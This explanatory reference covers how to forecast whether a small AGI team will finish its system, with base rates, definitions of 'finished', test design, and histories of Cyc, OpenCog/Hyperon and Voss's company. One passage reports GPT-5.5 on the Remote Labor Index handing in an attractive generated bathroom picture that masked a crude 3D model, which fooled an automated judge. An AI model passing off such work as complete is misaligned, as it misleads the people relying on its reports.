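# Forecasting when a small team will finish its AGI system

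## What is being forecast, and the terms used

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of mental tasks that people can. The largest AI companies are trying to build it with thousands of staff and enormous computing budgets. Small teams of a few to several dozen people are also trying, with far smaller budgets, and some announce a date by which they expect to finish.

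Outsiders such as investors, grant-makers and people with a job offer from the team need to decide whether to believe the team's predicted completion date, usually with little evidence. In a typical case, a dozen people have worked on their own design for years, the founder promises a finished system within another two or three years, and nobody outside the team has seen a test result.

### One team and the whole field

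A project forecast estimates when one named team will finish its own AGI system. Most published AGI forecasts are field forecasts, which estimate when anyone will build AGI. The field finishes when its fastest team does, so other teams can fail without delaying it. A single project can also end in an exit, which means that it stops without completing its system. The design may not work, the money may run out, the owners may sell, the aim may change, or the few people who understand the code may leave.

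The chance that at least one team finishes its AGI system can be much higher than the chance that a particular team does. Suppose twenty teams each have an independent 5% chance of finishing this year. The chance that all twenty miss is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one finishes is about 64%. Using that figure for a single team would overstate its chance by a factor of about thirteen. Real teams also have unequal chances, and a small team's chance is probably below average.

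The two kinds of forecast have gone wrong in opposite directions. Recent forecasts for the field mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what several groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though not by a lot. What they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

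| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
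| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was one of the forecasters, and he had expected more than most of them on the first two measures, so the typical miss was larger than the table suggests. Older forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 a tournament asked superforecasters and subject experts about four AI benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

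People who followed AI closely did rather better than that. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 of them, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated progress on one coding benchmark and underestimated revenue, forecasting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The scenario *AI 2027* describes very fast progress to AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the same authors, estimates that actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast.

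The founders of small AGI projects have mostly erred the other way, with dates that came and went before any system was finished.

The company leaders' record is therefore not a reason to trust a forecast by a small team's founder. Those leaders were forecasting progress at the front of the field, and they ran the organisations with the money and computers to push it forward. Fast progress elsewhere helps a small team only where the team can use it.

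### What a stated date is worth

People have predicted dates for AGI since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had offered a range. The years often differed by half a century, but many were a similar number of years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that the paper counts as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had a similar spread. One common explanation is that predictors choose a date near enough to make their work matter but too far off for anyone to check during their careers.

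Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts and non-experts were indistinguishable came from a misread spreadsheet, as Katja Grace explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Both authors agreed with her. They had taken a column recording how each person arrived at a date to show whether that person was an expert, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appear in both groups. Armstrong redid the count by occupation, using data he admitted was very sparse. The predictions still bunched together, most of all among people working specifically on AGI, who placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

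The AGI researchers also predicted earlier dates than other AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, the median date for predictions made since 2000 is 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have been better informed, but AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* includes another possible explanation, that a field attracts the people most optimistic about it, so its members lean early even if each of them reasons honestly. Publication adds to the effect because a near date makes better news than a distant one. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* lists both as likely sources of bias. Both apply to someone who has founded an AGI company and announced a date, whether or not the company's design is good.

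A founder's date also depends on an unstated condition. Armstrong and Sotala treat a plan as a kind of conditional prediction that if somebody carries out these steps, this result will follow. To turn the plan into a forecast, an outsider has to estimate the chance that the condition holds. Say the team has a 40% chance of keeping its money and staff for three years, and a 30% chance of success within that time if it does. The chance of getting there by this route is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. The 30% is a conditional forecast, which applies only if the stated condition is met. Founders tend to quote that number, or a higher one, as their overall chance of success.

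How much to trust a schedule depends on the kind of work that remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which takes hard work and money, from insight, which takes ideas that nobody has had yet. People estimate grind fairly well, at least on projects they are not part of, but it is very hard to predict when an insight will come. A chart might allot three months each to "port the code to new hardware", which is grind, and "solve common-sense reasoning", which is insight. Insight can come earlier or later than predicted, as the 2054 estimate for a famous mathematics problem shows. This uncertainty is a reason to widen a forecast, but only sometimes to make it later.

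### The terms, with small numbers

The inside view estimates a finish date from the project's own plan. If four parts remain and each is expected to take six months, the forecast is two years. The outside view starts from how similar projects turned out. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attributed over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because people who use it anchor on plans and scenarios and neglect statistics on past projects. A common form of this over-optimism is the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar projects did.

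The reference class is the set of similar projects. Collins's *The outside view* describes the simplest way to use it, which is to take the projects' average time to completion as the estimate, without adjustment. This works for railways, which builders nearly always finish eventually, but it works badly when most projects never finish, because the average includes only those that did.

In an invented class of forty software projects, ten finished and thirty ended without finishing, both groups after five years on average. The simple method gives five years. The base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in the class, is ten in forty, or 25%.

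The same records also give yearly rates. Forty projects at five years each make 200 project-years, during which there were ten completions and thirty exits. A project that is still going therefore has a 5% chance of completion and a 15% chance of exit per year. Each of these is a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. In the first year, 5% of projects finish, 15% exit and 80% carry on. In the second year, 5% of the remaining 80% finish, which adds 4 percentage points to the total share completed, and the table continues in the same way for later years.

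| By the end of year | Finished | Exited | Still working | "Finished" if exits are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 27% | 64% | 10% |
| 3 | 12% | 37% | 51% | 14% |
| 5 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 23% |
| 10 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 40% |
| Eventually | 25% | 75% | 0% | 100% |

The last column shows the forecast when the forecaster ignores the possibility that projects stop. The error is small at first and grows every year, until completion looks certain. Medical statisticians call this problem competing risks. They instead estimate the probability that the event occurs by a given time and that no competing event has come first, as *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* explains. In *Lessons learned*, a study of hospital patients, the estimated chance of death within 30 days was 0.37 when the analysts ignored that patients also go home, and 0.24 when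 they accounted for it.

The constant 5% is a simplification, since a team in its first month is very unlikely to finish and a team one test away from success has a much better chance than 5%. Forecasters of the whole field have also used hazard rates. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes an early attempt by Tom Davidson, who estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 based on the lack of success so far.

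A forecaster takes a starting probability from the reference class, then adjusts it using evidence about the particular team. The size of the adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a forecaster gives a team a 10% chance of finishing within three years, which is odds of 1 to 9. The team then reaches a milestone, an intermediate result that it had named in advance and that outsiders can check. The forecaster judges that a team on course would have had a 60% chance of reaching it by now, and a team not on course 20%. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 9 and the probability rises to 25%.

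A founder's confidence, such as repeating the date in an interview, is weak evidence because founders of teams that fail show it almost as often as those on course. Perhaps 95% of founders on course would repeat the date, compared with 90% of the rest. That ratio of about 1.06 raises the forecast from 10% to 10.5%.

### Probabilities by date, and a probability of never

No single year is a good forecast of when the invented project above will finish. Forecasters would usually give the median, the date by which completion becomes as likely as not, but this project has no median because its chance of completion never rises above 25%. The median for only the cases in which the project does finish falls early in the fourth year. A founder who says "a little over three years" could be right in this sense, even though the project has a 75% chance of failing.

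Forecasting a single year can mislead even for the whole field, which is much more likely than a small team to succeed eventually. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord writes that most people who hear "four years" take it to mean between three and five. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists newspaper articles that presented 2027 as a confident prediction, and others that reported a delay after comparing the group's old most likely year with a different kind of figure from its newer model.

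In spring 2026, a panel of experts used a better format. They first gave the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the likely years if so. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the median expert's answers as 80% for the first part and, for the second, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the two parts gives roughly 20%, 40% and 60% by those years, and leaves 20% for "not this century".

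A project forecast can take the same form, with a few dates that are closer together and a much larger probability left for "never". For the invented team, the forecast would be 5% within a year, 12% within three years, 22% within ten years and 75% never. The last figure is the easiest to check, because "never" becomes true on the day the project exits.

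## Deciding what will count as finished

The invented team above had a 22% chance of finishing within ten years, but that figure has no meaning until the forecaster defines "finishing". Two forecasters who agree about everything the team is doing could still answer 5% and 50% if one means a system that can do most office jobs and the other means a program that runs without crashing.

A team whose goal is "AGI" still has to decide what counts as finished, because definitions of AGI differ on whether current systems qualify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Of five families of definitions, the claim held only under those based on task performance. It failed under those based on human psychological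 tests, a scale of capability levels, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another assessor might disagree on details, but experts are similarly divided. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models, and the AGI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks today's systems fall short of it.

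### Four events that teams call finishing

A team may say it has finished when it has coded every part in its plan, when the parts run together as one system, when that system passes a test of general ability, or when the founder announces AGI. Some of these events can be much more likely than others. Larch, a team of twelve invented for this example, has a founder who promises AGI by the end of 2029.

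| Event by the end of 2029 | How the forecaster estimates it | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Larch has coded every planned part | From the team's pace so far | 60% |
| The whole system runs | 60% of the cases in which the code is complete | 36% |
| The system passes a test of general ability | 10% of the cases in which it runs | 4% |
| The founder announces AGI | 50% of the cases in which it runs, 5% of the others | 21% |

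The team has most control over the first event, and can bring it forward by dropping parts of the plan, such as a vision module, to leave less to code. Getting the whole system to run is harder, and may still leave it far from general ability. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) repeat Laird and Wray's warning that a design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may not extend to the rest without failing the ones it already meets.

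A team can announce AGI without having a working system. Even if Larch's founder would announce every real success, only about one announcement in six would be true on these figures (3.6% divided by 21.2%). Leaders of much larger organisations also claim AGI without a test. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived with the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. Neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

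For most outsiders the third event is the one that matters, so the forecaster needs a test.

### Final tests and how to game them

Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, wrote in a survey of the field that testing for finished AGI may be relatively straightforward, and that measuring partial progress is harder. His examples of tests for finished AGI were the Turing test and a robot that graduates from school or university. Language models have since made both tests look easier to pass without AGI.

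In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the machine. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* gives the example of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that convinced 33% of judges in 2014 that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old boy, which gave it an excuse for not knowing many things. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more careful version in 2025, with rules they had fixed in advance. A newer edition of *Artificial general intelligence* reports that judges who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A small team could therefore pass the test today by connecting its system to a rented model, even if its own design contributed nothing.

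Goertzel's university test requires a machine to enrol, take the same classes as the other students and earn the degree. It is meant to test learning, but language models can pass degree-level exams without attending a class. A team could also train its system on past papers or pick a course with predictable exams. A stricter examiner would use a course written after the team had handed over the system. The test is also slow, so a system that enrols in 2028 will not graduate before a 2029 deadline.

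Adams and colleagues describe a school version in which the system joins a real high-school class as a character on a screen. Hidden staff may transcribe speech and interpret gestures for it, so that researchers can test its reasoning before its sight and hearing work. If the team employs those staff, the staff could also do some of the reasoning for it.

Tests based on paid work are closer to what investors care about. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson argued in 2005 that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks people do for pay, with systems that can learn any of thousands of jobs. DeepLearning.AI's *How to test for artificial general intelligence* describes a smaller test, in which the system is trained for a remote job, such as answering calls in a call centre, and then does the job with continuing feedback. It passes if it works as well as a skilled person. A team could game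 this test by choosing the job first and building the system for it, so the examiner should choose the job, and only after the team has handed over the system.

The nearest existing test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI system completes a project only if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a top score of 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. The best system scored 2.5% when the test came out less than a year earlier. Stronger models have appeared since the 15.8% result.

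The same results show how a system can fool a careless judge. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. An automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, and human judges accepted 6.25%.

A high score would still not prove that the system could hold down a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while much of a real job is finding out what needs doing. When Epoch AI tried models on its own everyday work, the two leaders averaged 65% of the available marks, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October. A month later none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good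 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The coffee test, based on a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, may be the hardest to game. A robot has to enter a stranger's house, find the kitchen and make coffee to the owner's taste. It may ask questions but not receive physical help. Adams and colleagues thought that the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. But a team that makes only software would fail the test, however intelligent its system was.

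### Two attempts at a measurable definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system that does everything on the list scores 100%.

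| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
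| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, which includes tasks such as recalling a conversation from the day before or applying a formatting rule that the user explained earlier in the week. They also lost all 4 points for accurate recall because they often made things up.

These are still the newest official scores. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues showed only the same two models, and a November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still uses the 2025 figures. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it to score higher, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%. He also guessed that 100% would not be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to test.

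The score has some weaknesses as a test of whether a small team has finished. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but leave the choice of test questions open, so two graders can reach different totals. They admit that equal weighting is one choice among many. They also warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory. Such a system would count as finished under a forecasting question that required "at least 85%".

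Tests designed for people may also measure something different in machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a comparison in which language models' scores on human psychological questionnaires did not predict how the models ranked on matching tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Attitudes are very different from arithmetic or memory, so this is only indirect evidence against the AGI score, but still a good reason to include some real work in the test.

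Google DeepMind's framework from March 2026 has no total score, so strength in some faculties can't hide weakness in another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

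An examiner gives the system tasks that its makers have never seen, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The examiner calculates the percentage of these people the system beats on each of the ten faculties. A system that scores above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on every one. Scoring below the median on any faculty is a significant weakness.

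Nobody has yet scored a real system with the framework, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Half of the abilities on the list also lack good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, where they saw the largest gaps. A forecaster can still use the framework's rule that the system must reach a minimum on every ability.

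### When anyone can rent a stronger model

Public models also affect what readers will accept as finished. Suppose that in 2029 Larch presents a system that converses, writes simple programs and learns new games, all worse than a model anyone could rent in 2026. Customers would have no reason to buy it. Most investors would regard it as a failure, whatever definition the team had used, because they would have expected "AGI by 2029" to mean something at least as capable as existing products.

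The team could fairly reply that it never set out to build a better chatbot. Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason better. A program that learned continually on one desktop computer, and remembered in June what somebody taught it in January, would do something that GPT-5 could not do at all, according to the Hendrycks score. Goertzel, who has used GPT-6 Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

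However, a small team cannot assume that large companies' systems will stay weak at learning. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles leave out much of the real world's complexity. Even so, a claim to learn quickly is no longer enough to set a small project apart. The team would have to name the limits its system works under, such as one computer and a small amount of training data, and the system would have to pass within them.

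The fairest solution is to write two questions. One uses the makers' own definition, copied from a public statement on the day the question opens so that they cannot loosen it later. The other requires the system to beat a named public model on a named test. Naming the model matters because "the best model available at the time" gets harder to beat every year, so a question worded that way could have a very different probability.

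### Writing a question that can be settled

The definition of "finished" should start with the test and list everything that could change the result. Adams and colleagues warned that researchers who leave the system's tasks and environment unspecified may get a convincing demonstration that nobody else can repeat. The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The question should therefore specify what tools the system may use, whether it may call on another company's model, and how many attempts it gets.

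The next step is to choose who runs the test. Aguilera Briones recommends checking who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. In a small team, the founder often fills all four roles. An outside examiner costs money, so the forecasting question should also specify who pays.

The deadline should leave the examiner time to finish. The question also needs a rule for a team that closes or refuses access. Suppose that, of a hundred similar teams, three pass, 27 take the test and fail, and 70 refuse or have already closed. If the 70 count as failures, the success rate is 3%. If the forecaster cancels the question for those teams, it is 10% (three in 30). Teams with weak systems have the most reason to refuse, so cancelling overstates how often teams succeed. Counting refusal as failure wrongly gives a "no" to a team that succeeds in secret, but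 outsiders could not have verified that success.

Any condition, such as new funding, belongs in a separate question that asks for a conditional forecast.

A full question for Larch might read as follows, with an invented examiner.

> Will Larch's AGI system pass the following test by 31 December 2029? Larch must give one version of its system to the Northgate Institute by 31 August 2029 and may not change it afterwards. Northgate has no financial tie to Larch, and the author of this question pays its costs. If Northgate withdraws, the author will name another independent examiner before anyone has seen a result. Northgate will draw five jobs at random from a secret list of forty remote jobs that it wrote before this question opened. In each job the system will get the training that a new employee would get, then work for two weeks on the same assignments as ten experienced people. Human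 judges who do not know which worker did what will grade the results. The system passes a job if its average grade is at least equal to the median person's. To pass the test, the system must pass at least four of the five jobs. One month later it must also answer questions about what happened during the work at least as accurately as the median person. It may use the same software as the human workers and keep its own records. It may not use human help or an AI model that another organisation made. Larch may try twice, with new jobs the second time. The answer is "yes" if Northgate publishes a pass by the deadline. In every other case it is "no", including if Larch closes, sells or abandons the project, refuses access, or announces AGI without taking the test. A second question has the same rules but is void unless Larch reports at least $10 million in new investment by 31 December 2027.

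## Comparing founders' dates with what happened

Founders' forecasts are seldom as exact as the question about Larch. They give their dates in articles, roadmaps and interviews, often with a condition such as "if we get the funding". An outsider has to work out what they promised, by when, and whether they meant their own project or the whole field. Three projects have lasted long enough for this to be worth doing: Cyc, OpenCog (with its successor, Hyperon) and the company of the entrepreneur Peter Voss. None has produced a system that outsiders accept as AGI.

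### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense by typing it in. He had already written two programs that made discoveries with little help. One rediscovered prime numbers, and the other helped him design fleets that won a war-game tournament two years running. Both eventually stopped making new discoveries. Lenat decided that people can keep making them because they draw on a huge stock of ordinary knowledge, and that a machine would need the same.

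According to Wolfram's *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), Lenat's method was to write facts about the world as statements of logic and have the computer combine them to reach conclusions. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) gives examples, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts because readers already know them.

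Lenat wanted people to enter these facts by hand because he thought a program needed them before it could learn by reading. A program can't determine whether the pen in "the box is in the pen" is a writing tool or an enclosure unless it has facts about roughly how big boxes and pens are. It can't get those facts by reading until it can interpret sentences like this one. Lenat planned to have people enter enough knowledge for the program to start reading, after which it would learn the rest with less and less help. He called this priming the pump. Everything else he promised for Cyc depended on the program starting to learn by reading, so the date of that change is the one to compare with what happened.

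In a 1985 plan, Lenat and two colleagues expected to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993. They estimated that one person could encode about a paragraph a day and that the job would take 150 person-years. With a staff of 20, that comes to seven and a half years, so the schedule followed from the estimate, while the later dates were based on less calculation.

| Stated in | What Lenat expected | What existed when the date came |
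|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 articles encoded by 1993, then practical use | A system that the team had largely rewritten around 1990 |
| 1990 | Pump primed by 1995 | About a million handmade rules, but no take-off in learning by reading |
| 1995 | Learning by reading and discovery within about ten years | In 2005, an online game in which the public checked Cyc's facts |
| 1997–98 | A generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025 | No sign of one |
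| 2001 | 100 million rules by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | About 30 million rules by 2022 |

The 1995 article is the most useful of these statements because Lenat wrote it in the year the pump was due to start. He reported about a million rules, which matched the original plan as he described it, but four years earlier he had put the threshold at about ten million facts. He also wrote that the team was only now "moving toward the transition point" at which Cyc could learn from text.

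Lenat argued in the same article that the exact number of rules was misleading. Cyc covered roughly a thousand occupations, and a single rule that people in one occupation rarely belong to another replaced about a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A smaller count could therefore mean better engineering. But this left outsiders with no way to tell how far Cyc had come, since the count was the main figure the team had published.

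The rewrite around 1990 delayed the team by several years. The original language handled simple facts well but was awkward for statements about beliefs or about other statements, so the team moved to a richer language and re-entered its knowledge. The total was about a million rules in both 1990 and 1995, so the totals alone would not have shown this work.

Lenat also wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". If he meant it, his dates were estimates of when Cyc would be ready in the unlikely case that it worked, rather than ordinary forecasts. The "little over three years" for the invented project with a 25% chance of finishing was the same kind of estimate.

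By 2001 Cyc had 1.5 million rules, and Lenat now expected volunteers on the internet to enter ten million in 2002 alone. The company released part of the system as OpenCyc to attract them. It released the last version in 2012 and withdrew OpenCyc in 2017.

Lenat considered Cyc more or less done in 2016, when it turned to commercial work. Its customers got something narrower than the early plans. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), one project helped the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, find patients for clinical studies. The developers had to add new medical information to Cyc and build a new way for doctors to type in questions. A system that could learn by reading should have needed much less of this work.

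Lenat died in 2023. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu (2025) estimates that it produced about 30 million rules and used about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is 13 times the 150 person-years in the 1985 plan, and the turning point still had not come. Liu pieced the figures together from decades of talks, articles and news reports, but no plausible correction would bring the effort close to the plan.

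The cost of a rule is a better sign of whether Cyc ever began teaching itself, because self-teaching would make new rules very cheap. Liu estimates that a rule cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. The drop is real, but it can be explained without self-teaching, since people get faster with practice and a company's written business rules are easier to encode than common sense. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, never entered the system in public benchmarks, so outsiders can't rule out abilities that the company kept private. Still, Cycorp showed no such abilities in forty years, which is fairly strong evidence that Cyc had none worth showing.

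### OpenCog and Hyperon

Ben Goertzel and his colleagues began OpenCog around 2009, after about twelve years of work on two earlier AGI projects, Webmind and Novamente. They combined several methods because they did not expect any single one to be enough. One part of the system recognised images, another evolved small programs until they fitted a set of examples, and a third parsed English with hand-written rules. The parts would share information through the Atomspace, a network of facts and the links between them.

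In 2011 the OpenCog website had a roadmap that started with a game character at the level of a toddler in 2011–12 and went through further stages to "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–21. This was more useful than most such promises because outsiders could check progress against the early stages within a year or two.

Progress was quick at first. The team built chatbots and virtual worlds for training characters, and did some work with robots. These were parts of the toddler stage, though a character that can move around a game world may have very little of a toddler's ability to learn. By early 2019, when the human-level stage was due to begin, the project was far from reaching it. The image and program-breeding parts had never run on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. The parser had the usual weaknesses of hand-written rules, such as errors on ambiguous sentences. The Atomspace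 ran badly across several machines and had not connected the other parts. Investors and developers had lost interest.

Goertzel has been fairly frank about the state of such systems. He and Yu wrote in a later roadmap, *From here to AGI*, that complex designs aimed at AGI "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested", which is roughly what a sceptical outsider would have said about OpenCog.

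*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) presents the team's next system, Hyperon, as a mostly from-the-ground-up rewrite that keeps similar ideas about how a mind works but changes much of the mathematics, software and algorithms. The paper also gives a new roadmap, which it calls tentative. As with Cyc, the project's age is a poor measure of how much work has gone into the present system.

Goertzel has given several dates since the rewrite began, and most of them are not about Hyperon.

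| Stated in | What Goertzel expected | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Human-level AGI "fairly likely" in 5–7 years, given reasonable funding | His own project |
| July 2020 | Human-level AGI in 5–20 years | The field |
| Early 2024 | Most likely 2029 or 2030, possibly 2027 | The field |
| January 2026 | Best guess 2027–28, with 2026 possible but not probable | The field |

Both 2020 statements come from an interview quoted in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* Goertzel gave the 2024 dates at a conference in Panama, according to Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. The newest row is from Goertzel's *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026). Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a recent debate, has a chapter headed "Ben's AGI Timeline: 2029".

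The "2027–28" forecast from the head of Hyperon covers the whole field. In January 2026 he named Hyperon as one of several approaches, alongside the work of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and "many, many others" in less public settings. Hyperon's own chance of reaching AGI by 2028 must therefore be lower than the field's.

The only project forecast, Goertzel's, has not expired. Its range of five to seven years from July 2020 runs from July 2025 to July 2027, so about seven months remain as of December 2026. If there is no result by July 2027, Goertzel can say that he never had the "reasonable funding", and nobody can contradict him because he did not name a sum.

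In the 2020 interview, Goertzel also predicted that deep neural networks, the method behind today's leading models, would "run out of steam fairly soon", and that this would start a shift towards his own kind of AGI research. He thought Google and OpenAI were spending their money on intellectual dead ends. In the six years since, deep neural networks have produced most of the progress described at the start of this reference. He was wrong that they would stall soon, but he may yet be right that they will not lead to AGI by themselves, which he still believed in January 2026. A founder's forecasts about rivals can often be checked earlier than the forecast about the founder's own system, and they give some evidence of the founder's judgement.

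Robotics & Automation News reported that Goertzel's organisation and its partners presented an early release, Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1, at the Web Summit in Lisbon in late 2025. In the announcement by the ASI Alliance, the group of organisations he leads, Goertzel called it a place for developers to experiment and said "there is still work to be done on the framework". He also reported fast, scalable versions of the Atomspace and of MeTTa, the project's programming language. If so, the team has fixed one of OpenCog's worst practical problems. But these are tools for building an AGI system, and the team was releasing an alpha version of them more than five years into a five-to-seven-year forecast.

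### Peter Voss's company

Voss founded Adaptive AI in 2001. In 2008 he started a second firm, Smart Action, which used the same technology to answer business phone calls. In an interview in about 2010, he said he expected AGI within a decade, by around 2020, if he could get the funding. He had changed his view by April 2014, when *Peter Voss on AI* (Danaylov, 2014) listed his "[revised] optimism" about the timeline among the topics of a new interview.

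In *The Secret is Out*, an article from about the turn of 2026, Voss writes that the company had an AGI prototype around 2019 that "delivered several impressive demos", and that it returned to commercial work shortly afterwards. To make the system reliable enough for call centres, the team added many hand-written rules about language, logic and each customer's business. Voss calls this the "Narrow AI Trap" and says he entered it knowingly. The company, by then called Aigo, sold the result as a "chatbot with a brain". Its customers included the flower seller 1-800-Flowers, according to an Intel podcast.

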